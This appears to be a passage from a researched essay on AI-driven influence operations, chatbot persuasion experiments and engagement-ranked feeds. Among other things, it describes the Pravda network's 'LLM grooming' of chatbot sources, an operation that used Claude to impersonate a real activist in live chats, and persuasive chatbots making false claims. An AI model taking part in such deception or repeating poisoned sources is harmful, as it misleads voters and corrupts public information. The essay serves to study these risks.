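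Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, who published the papers as *The GoLaxy Documents*, argued in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that such propaganda was "operational, sophisticated and already reshaping" how people can manipulate opinion. The documents are much better evidence of GoLaxy's ambitions than of its results. Most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The New York Times could not tell from them whether GoLaxy had ever used its system to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically, and GoLaxy denies running bot networks at all. Doublethink Lab could confidently tie only four social media accounts to the company. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy, but the public still turned against the policy. Ohlberg judged in April 2026 that fully autonomous systems were still largely in testing.

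The people who run the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites, seem to be publishing for language models. The sites put out over 3.6 million articles in 2024, most of them copied from Russian state media, officials and friendly influencers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* explains that the sites are so hard for people to use that the project's researchers took chatbots to be the real audience. They call the tactic LLM grooming. If enough pages repeat a story, a language model may absorb it in training or find it when searching the web.

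Estimates of how well this works differ widely, mainly because researchers ask different questions. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's stories about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, then tried 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories on four chatbots. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, according to a summary from the University of Technology Sydney (2025). Alyukov and colleagues blame gaps in coverage more than grooming. When reputable outlets have written nothing about a subject, a chatbot uses whatever is left, much as ChatGPT used an amateur's website for voting advice in Quebec. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a deliberate search for such gaps. On contested subjects, both models GDI tested repeated disputed or false claims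 in about 70 per cent of their answers.

The sources that AI assistants cite also depend heavily on the language of the question. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examines 18,263 answers that four assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6 per cent of the answers in Russian, 9.8 per cent of those in English and 4.0 per cent of those in Latvian. This category of sources includes far more than the Pravda network, and an answer can cite a source in order to rebut it. The rate did not rise as the election approached, which suggests that the cause was mostly how the assistants search.

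The Pravda network may also be recycling AI output. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR analysed the German Pravda site and found that 80 per cent of its sources were Telegram channels, including one called Lame Duck. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operator who used ChatGPT to write German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"). If these are the same channel, text written by ChatGPT was passing through Telegram and Pravda on its way to other chatbots. In NDR's own test, however, chatbots cited the network in only 2 of 30 queries.

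The American Sunlight Project estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine from chatbots each month. It multiplied survey data on who gets news from chatbots by the popularity of Ukraine in Google searches and by other figures, so the estimate could be far off. It works out to about one answer a month for every 900 people in the EU, and it does not measure how many recipients believed what they read.

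### AI in open campaigning

An advertisement that names its sponsor can still deceive voters, although it is not an influence operation. If a campaign uses AI to generate a video of an opponent giving a speech the opponent never gave, viewers who believe it are deceived about something relevant to their vote. But a campaign that generates a shot of a wheat field with AI instead of buying stock footage has told voters nothing false about anybody. A count of AI-generated ads that includes both kinds is therefore a poor measure of deception.

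### Do such campaigns change minds?

The most careful study of this question is about an operation from before the current AI boom. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, posted on Twitter under the names of invented Americans. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (2023), Eady and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the campaign and collected posts from the accounts each person followed. They estimated how many Russian posts could have appeared in each person's feed, including posts shared by friends. They then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their views more than people with less, or voted differently.

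A study of Russian trolls on Twitter during the 2016 US election found no meaningful relationship between exposure to their posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, which fell mostly on strong Republicans, who were already unlikely to vote for Hillary Clinton. Users also saw far more posts from ordinary news outlets and politicians than from the trolls.

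The survey by Eady and colleagues is good evidence against a large effect on Twitter users, but much weaker evidence against a small one. Facebook's election notice in 2010 raised turnout by only about half a percentage point, and detecting that took an experiment on 61 million people. A simple comparison between two groups of 750 has a margin of error of about five points. Eady and colleagues could get a more precise estimate by interviewing the same people repeatedly, but a survey of that size would still miss an effect as small as Facebook's. Donald Trump won in 2016 by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, so small effects can matter.

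The study also left out Facebook and Instagram, where the trolls were active too. It could not account for the emails that Russian intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked, which most Americans heard about from the ordinary news.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about generative AI were overblown for similar reasons. AI can produce more misinformation, but they argued that this would not in itself bring a larger audience, because there was already plenty and most people see little of it since they don't look for it. AI can also make misinformation more convincing, but a real photograph with a false caption has long been enough to persuade people inclined to believe it. They also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would add much.

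The cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly support them. LKM's thousands of articles went largely unread, and GoLaxy struggled to keep fake accounts active. Use of these tools is certainly growing. The EU's diplomatic service found AI in 27 per cent of the foreign manipulation incidents it recorded in 2025, according to Centrum.cz, a rise of 259 per cent in a year. But that figure counts attempts, whether or not they influenced anyone.

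Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) are more worried. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science, they describe networks of AI-controlled personas that each keep a stable identity and a memory. The personas work towards a shared goal without repeating one another, adjust to the replies they get, and need little supervision. They argue that the appearance of agreement is more dangerous than any one message, because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. Someone who ignores a stranger's post about a new housing estate may reconsider after forty apparent neighbours complain about it in different ways over a month. The 22 authors include Nick Bostrom, whose warnings about superintelligence Kate Crawford called a distraction in 2016, and Gary Marcus, who complains about doom talk.

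Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument is weaker against swarms of fake accounts than against the fear of more articles, because a swarm makes a view look widely shared, and people respond to what others seem to think even when they aren't looking for news. But a swarm still needs accounts that platforms don't remove and real people who notice them. The Science paper is also a forecast and doesn't measure the effects of swarms already in use.

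Some operators have started to solve the audience problem in ways that the forecast would predict. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an earlier influence-for-hire business used Claude to run 100 personas on Facebook and X. The business favoured persistence over going viral, and its personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. A network linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK went further. It cloned a real activist's Telegram account, had Claude study about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, and used the result to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, none of them realised. His contacts already trusted him, so the network didn't have to build an audience. Anthropic put the whole operation in category two because its content spread mainly through the group's own media, but a scale that measures reach will give a private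 conversation a low score, however persuasive it is.

### The operations nobody caught

Nearly all of this evidence comes from operations that somebody caught, so careless ones are probably over-represented. An operation good enough to pass for public opinion would not appear in a threat report. Fewer people are now looking for such campaigns because the Trump administration dismantled several of the American teams that warned the public about them.

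The AI companies also see only part of the process. Anthropic can watch an operator plan and write, but once the posts go out it has to rely on public evidence. It sees nothing of operators who run open-weight models on their own machines. OpenAI could see into the Chinese police campaign only because somebody involved asked ChatGPT to help plan it and later to polish a status report. The posts that OpenAI then found online did not appear to come from its models.

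The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Anthropic says it picked its most notable cases, so the average misuse is probably less impressive. It also shut some operations down before they could find readers, which partly explains their low scores. Even Eady and colleagues could count only the accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

None of this shows that the hidden operations are succeeding. A few sources avoid the worst of the problem because they come from inside the operations. A GoLaxy employee, apparently angry about pay and conditions, seems to have leaked the company's files, and a Chinese police unit wrote its reports for superiors. Both GoLaxy and the police unit had reason to boast, yet GoLaxy complained of too little money and trouble with fake accounts, and the police unit recorded that more than 99 per cent of its posts had drawn fewer than 300 shares or comments.

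## How well does AI persuade people, and does targeting add anything?

Most of the influence operations that investigators have caught reached few people, so they provide little evidence of how much such messages persuade those who read them. To study this, researchers pay people to take part in experiments. In these, a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot can move people's political views by several points on a 100-point scale, but most of the change fades within months. Giving the chatbot personal details about the participant usually adds very little. Outside the laboratory, the main difficulty is getting people to start the conversation.

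### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was the brand under which the British company SCL sold psychological profiles of voters to political campaigns. In 2014 SCL signed a contract for data that Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, was collecting through a personality quiz on Facebook. About 300,000 people used Kogan's app, which also gathered data on their Facebook friends. Facebook put the total at up to 87 million people. Kogan predicted their personalities from the quiz answers and the pages they had liked. SCL matched his predictions for about 30 million American voters with electoral rolls and consumer records to find clusters of similar people and show each cluster its own advertisements. The scandal broke in 2018, and the company soon shut down. American regulators later fined Facebook $5 billion, according to Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit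 Vote, Watchdog Concludes*.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), spent three years on the case and reviewed 700 terabytes of material. SCL had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The files it recovered contained less: one set had about 3,000 data points on 100 million people, and the personality profiles had ten data points on 30 million. SCL did most of its analysis with free software available to any data scientist. Its models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but the ICO judged that they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. In internal messages, SCL staff doubted their bosses' public claims.

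The ICO's letter is good evidence that SCL oversold its methods, but it provides no evidence on whether the advertisements changed any votes. The ICO was investigating the handling of personal data, and it could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data, or which parts. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) makes the fair complaint that the letter was limited in scope and that politicians then presented it as clearing everyone of wrongdoing.

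The best-known evidence that psychological targeting works comes from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), which studied advertisements for products rather than political candidates. In tests on more than 3.5 million people, advertisements that matched a person's personality drew 40 per cent more clicks and 50 per cent more purchases than ones that did not, according to Scientific American. These increases are relative, so if two people in every 10,000 buy a lipstick after seeing an ordinary advertisement, three would buy it after seeing a matched one.

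### How to measure a change of mind

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support a tax on sugary drinks. They ask 2,000 people to rate their support for it from 0 to 100, then randomly assign each person to chat with either a bot that argues for the tax or a bot that talks about gardening. Then everyone rates their support again. If average support rises from 50 to 60 in the first group and from 50 to 51 in the gardening group, the effect is nine points. The researchers include the gardening group because people sometimes change their answers just because they were asked twice. Random assignment means that, apart from the conversation, the groups differ only by chance. To find out whether the change lasts, the researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later.

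A shift of a few points can mean different things. If ten people each raise their support from 45 to 55, the average rises by ten points and all ten go from mild opposition to mild support. If they each go from 15 to 25, the average rises just as much, but all ten are still opposed. Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by counting how many people support a policy, so that ten points means one more supporter for every ten people.

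### What ten minutes of conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments. Almost 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted their views by 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

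Lin and colleagues, in a Nature paper published the same day, tried the harder task of changing how people felt about candidates. A few months before the 2024 election, about 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and explained their reasons in writing. The researchers gave these reasons to a chatbot, which spent about six minutes arguing for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, as Smithsonian Magazine describes. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, which Bailey and Torres (2025) put at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020. Lin and colleagues also ran experiments in Canada and Poland, and Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, puts the larger shifts at roughly 10 points. The American result is more sobering for anyone hoping to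 swing an election, because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before.

These shifts fade over weeks and months. In the Science experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot raised the share of Americans who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up, at five to ten months, by which time the effect of a single chat had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

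The same researchers tested whether skilled people could do better. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The chatbots still beat the debaters by 4.6 points, and they beat professional canvassers by 5.9. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader. The human persuaders' effect also faded faster and was no longer detectable at the follow-up.

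Chatbots also seem to have become more persuasive relative to advertisements. In the earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, two versions of Anthropic's Claude were about as persuasive as real campaign videos. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that they were more persuasive than the advertisements. The chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for the chatbots and an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement from the earlier study.

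### Size, training and facts

In the Science experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues varied four things that might make a chatbot persuasive: its size, whether its developers trained it to persuade, how many facts it can draw on and how much information it has about its audience. The table shows how many points each change added to persuasion on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
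| Giving the model personal data about the reader | 0.43 |
| Using ten times the computing power to train it | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness (open models) | 2.32 |
| Swapping an older version of GPT-4o for a newer one of similar size | 3.50 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but a company would need ten times as much computing power to gain a point and a half. Training a small model to persuade was cheaper and added more. The researchers used some 56,000 earlier conversations to teach a model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. They then had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small version of Meta's Llama, which can run on a laptop, from about six points to nine, level with the older GPT-4o. The concern is therefore that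 many others, as well as the richest companies, could have persuasive models. The method did much less for models that companies had already trained heavily, adding 0.63 points on average.

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Chatbots told to appeal to the reader's moral values were less persuasive than those simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

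The contest with the debaters gives stronger evidence. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the chatbots produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a chatbot to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. People who talked to the limited chatbot also felt they had learned less and heard weaker arguments. Still, a cap on length also restricts other ways of persuading, such as telling stories and answering objections, so the result doesn't prove that the facts made the chatbot persuasive.

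Chen and colleagues give reason to doubt that using facts always makes a model more persuasive. In August and November 2025, they gave newer models the same instruction to use facts that had worked well in the Science experiments, and found no advantage overall. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Across their conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with changing minds, whereas urging people to do something, such as ringing their state representative, had a strong one. They did not assign these tactics at random, so the models may have suggested a phone call more often to people who already seemed convinced. The safest reading is that fast, detailed argument persuades people, but that nobody has yet found a method that works for every model.

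### The cost in accuracy

Many of the chatbots' factual claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims from the Science experiments and found 81 per cent accurate. They did most of the checking with another language model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue from facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

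The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for a chatbot that combined every advantage. Its conversations contained about 22 claims each, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

The falsehoods seem to be more a side effect than a means of persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the Science and the Nature papers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that it's "not like lies are more compelling than truth". Chatbots may make false claims because they run out of good ones when they have to produce 22 in nine minutes.

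False claims don't seem to be less persuasive than true ones either. In the contest with human persuaders, both had about the same association with persuasion, and how often a chatbot was wrong had almost no bearing on whether people suspected it of lying. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so the problem isn't inevitable. But when a chatbot changes minds partly with false claims that readers can't detect, its influence is partly manipulation, whether or not anyone intended to deceive them.

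Inaccuracy may also favour one side. In a commentary on the Nature paper, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that chatbots could exploit gaps in what they know and spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when told to be truthful, according to Nature Asia (2025).

### Does it help to know the person?

The case for tailoring rests largely on one experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had Americans debate either GPT-4 or another person in 600 short online debates. In half of the debates, the opponent saw six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 with those facts and a human without them were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not detectably more persuasive than a person, and human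 opponents who saw the facts were not detectably more persuasive than those who didn't.

That figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it. The evidence that the data itself made GPT-4 more persuasive is weaker. GPT-4 did better with the data than without it, but the difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.04). The experiment spread 900 participants over 12 conditions, and Salvi and colleagues measured opinions only just before and just after the debate, so they couldn't tell whether the change lasted.

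The *Science* experiments were more than 80 times as large. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots the reader's starting opinion and reasons, and trained others on that and nine further details, including age, gender and party. The gain from personalisation averaged 0.43 points and never exceeded one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The wider evidence is limited and mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tested personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites some successes for messages tailored to personality or values, but also large studies in which tailoring added little to a good generic prompt.

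The results may conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little space, a debater has to pick the right argument, and knowing that the opponent is a retired teacher might help. A chatbot with 300 words a turn can try every argument it has and see which one the teacher answers. Even with no data beforehand, it also learns about people by talking to them, and can respond when a woman says she is worried about her rent. So the small gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured is what personal data adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person. Tailoring could matter more for a leaflet or an advertisement, which can't adjust to the reader's replies.

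These experiments test the choice of what to say to people, not whom to say it to. Data may help most in choosing whom to address, judging by *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In that study, chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, which meant going to another website and entering a name and an email address. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the proportion who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

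Changing people's minds and getting them to act were separate skills. The chatbot versions that shifted opinions most were no better than the rest at getting signatures, and the fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and got signatures mainly from people who already did. A campaign that knows which of its supporters rarely vote could therefore focus on them instead of its opponents. Facebook's 2010 election-day notice worked similarly, by prompting people to do something most of them already approved of.

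These studies don't test Zeynep Tufekci's fear about people on the verge of mania. Someone's age, party and a few sentences about taxes don't reveal when they are most vulnerable, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve an experiment that tries to exploit such a moment. The finding that tailoring adds little applies to ordinary political arguments that use ordinary personal details.

### Outside the laboratory

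The people in these experiments were paid to take part, but real voters can leave the conversation whenever they like. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. Even when they offered a dollar for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (under 1 per cent) typed two or more messages. The people who came through Meta also seemed less engaged or less open to persuasion than the paid survey-takers.

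Video advertisements also lose much of their effect outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube. The median guess was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent.

From these figures Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, against $100 for YouTube advertisements. This comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that advertisements keep only 1 per cent of their laboratory effect, the most pessimistic of the 12 guesses, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. With the median guess, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The newer chatbots were at best about 2.3 times as persuasive as advertisements. That would lower their cost to between $21 and $32, so on these numbers advertisements would still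 be the better buy for a campaign.

Elections also differ from most of these experiments, in which a single chatbot argues one case and nobody replies. In an election, a rival can answer the argument, run its own chatbot or try to discredit the first one. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive with those who had reason to think it was politically biased. Disclosing that the speaker is a machine offers less protection. Chen and colleagues had one chatbot pose as a human and another say it was an AI, and found no difference in how persuasive they were. The AI in Lin and colleagues' research persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to.

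To see how these obstacles combine, suppose a campaign sends 1,000,000 voters a link to its chatbot. If 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, have a conversation, and 3 per cent of those change their vote, the campaign gains 600 votes. The table shows the effect of changing one of those numbers.

| Change to the campaign | Conversations | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 600 |
| Personal data makes the bot 5% more persuasive | 20,000 | 630 |
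| The campaign builds the most persuasive bot it can (69% better) | 20,000 | 1,014 |
| Only 0.9% converse, as on Meta | 9,000 | 270 |
| The campaign reaches twice as many voters | 40,000 | 1,200 |
| 20% converse | 200,000 | 6,000 |
| Everyone it reaches converses | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |

The 5 per cent is roughly what 0.43 points adds to an effect of 9.4, and the 69 per cent is Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate of how far their best combination of model, training, prompt and personal data would beat the average. Doubling any of the three starting numbers doubles the votes, but some can rise further than others. The best bot in the Science experiments would increase the result by less than a factor of two, and the number of voters limits how many people a campaign can reach. Only 2 per cent of the people this campaign contacts talk to its bot, which leaves room for a fiftyfold increase, so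 the share who converse matters most. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that researchers have concentrated on how persuasive messages are and neglected how many people see them.

Timing can shrink the gain further. If the conversations take place a month before the election and the effect fades as it did in the Science experiments, about 240 of the 600 votes would be left. That could still decide a close local contest, but it would take hundreds of such campaigns, all on the same side, to overturn a national one.

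The calculation is different for chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without anyone having to send them a link or pay them a dollar. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind the most capable models could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions those models will argue for. Such a company would start much nearer the bottom row of the table than any campaign could.

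## Do feeds and chatbots built for engagement manipulate their users?

Social media platforms and the big chatbot companies mostly want their users' time, because people who stay longer see more advertisements or keep paying for a subscription. Experiments show fairly clearly that feeds ranked for engagement contain more anger and hostility than feeds that show the newest posts. The ranking has a smaller effect on people's opinions, and some of the largest studies found none. Researchers know less about chatbots, but some chatbots flatter their users or make it awkward to say goodbye.

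### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens X, the software gathers a few thousand posts and shows about 35. To choose, it predicts how likely this particular person is to react to each post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or sharing it. It multiplies each chance by a weight that X has set for that reaction, then adds up the results. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code gives a formula that amounts to this:

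score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The sum includes a term for each kind of reaction. The feed then adjusts the scores, for example by lowering them for repeated posts by one author, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

Suppose the software gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, and is comparing two posts about a new cycle lane. One calmly explains the route, and the other calls everybody who supports the lane an idiot.

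| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Angry post | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 |

The angry post ranks higher, although this reader is half as likely to like it. Even the angry post has only a 4 per cent chance of a reply, so most people who see it near the top of their feed will not reply to it.

These weights are invented, but the ratio between them is realistic. In the code Twitter released in 2023, before it became X, a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. X published code with its current weights in 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code, puts a like at 0.5 and a reply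 at 5.

A high weight for replies doesn't prove that X values arguments. People reply to posts much less often than they like them, so replies would hardly affect the ranking without a larger weight. Some reactions also count against a post. By the blogger's figures, a report to the moderators has a weight of −468, compared with 1 for a like. If the software estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that our reader would report the angry post, that post's score would fall from 0.45 to about −0.02, well below the calm post's score. The formula therefore favours posts that people will argue with but won't report.

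Feeds can also reward reactions that people don't choose to make. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* approved of Twitter's 2023 code because the code seemed not to count pausing while scrolling. Rewarding pauses would promote posts that people stare at but don't want more of. X's 2026 code, however, predicts how many seconds a person will spend on a post and gives those seconds a small positive weight.

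### What ranking for engagement puts in front of people

People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed might only mean that they follow angry accounts. To separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from users' own choices, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated all the tweets in random order.

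The tweets the ranking picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. For men's heights it is about 7 centimetres, so a gap of 0.47 would be a little over 3 centimetres. That difference is easy to see in the averages of two crowds, though many men in the shorter crowd would still be taller than many in the other. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

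Milli and colleagues also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like these. People rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall, but rated the ranked political tweets lower than the newest ones. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their feed. This is some of the best evidence that engagement ranking partly bypasses people's judgement, at least on politics.

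Ranking feeds by what people say they want also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt users' feeds from tweets the users had said they wanted, hostility fell, but almost entirely because tweets from the other side disappeared. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

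A more recent study suggests why the ranking misjudges people. Ziv Epstein and colleagues gave 715 X users a questionnaire about their values, then compared the posts in each person's ranked feed with those from accounts they followed. Posts that clashed with a person's values were more likely to be promoted than those that matched, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). People reply to things that annoy them, and the formula counts annoyed and friendly replies the same way. The effect was stronger for Democrats, as Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports.

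William Brady and colleagues studied feeds outside X, since results from X might be a special case or reflect interference by its owner. They wrote their own ranking algorithms for Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders do so, and randomly gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The feed built for engagement contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Users given this feed came to think that their network was more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently themselves.

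The third feed on Bluesky gave less prominence to the most prolific and toxic posters. This reduced outrage, and after the election the feed's users enjoyed the site more than users of the engagement feed did.

### What the feeds do to opinions

The best-known attempt to measure effects on opinion took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, showed some users the newest posts first. For others, they cut reshared posts, political advertisements or posts from like-minded sources. The newest-first feed changed how much political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms. None of the changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

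Two later experiments changed feeds based on the posts' content, and both found a small effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model labelled political posts that expressed several kinds of partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. For a week, the extension moved them down in some people's feeds and added extra ones to others'. People who saw fewer of them felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

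Piccardi and colleagues point out that Americans took about three years to drift apart by that much. The comparison makes the result sound more certain than it is, because the margin of error puts the warming anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The anger and sadness people reported while scrolling also changed, by about four or five points out of 100, but that difference was gone by the final survey.

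*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger and longer experiment, found a similar but weaker effect. It tested five gentler rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months. All five promoted or added constructive posts, such as ones likely to appeal to both parties or news from reliable outlets, and only one also pushed hostile posts down. On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, equivalent to a difference of about 2 millimetres in men's height. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The browser extension that re-ranked the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so the feeds on participants' phones stayed as they were.

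Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that best explains the earlier null results, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the newest-first feed, chosen at random. About three-quarters had already been using the ranked feed, and those assigned to switch it off did not change their opinions.

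Turning the ranking on did change the political views of the 1,206 people who had previously chosen the newest-first feed. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans care about, such as crime and immigration. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

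Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is a change in whom people follow. X's ranking promoted political activists and showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. Some people who saw conservative activists' posts this way began to follow them. A newest-first feed shows posts from everyone a person follows, so switching to it doesn't remove the activists' posts. If Facebook's feed works in the same way, the 2020 experiments came too late to undo the effects of years of ranking. Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, that people who had deliberately avoided the ranked feed were easier to sway than everybody else.

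Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. X's ranked feed changed opinions about current events but not people's party or their dislike of the other party. Those attachments are old and firm, and many people had probably thought less about the Trump investigations. Piccardi and colleagues did shift dislike of the other party, but they removed about 90 per cent of the hostile posts, whereas switching to a newest-first feed leaves in place every hostile post by an account the person follows. They also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, which would exclude people who use X only for football.

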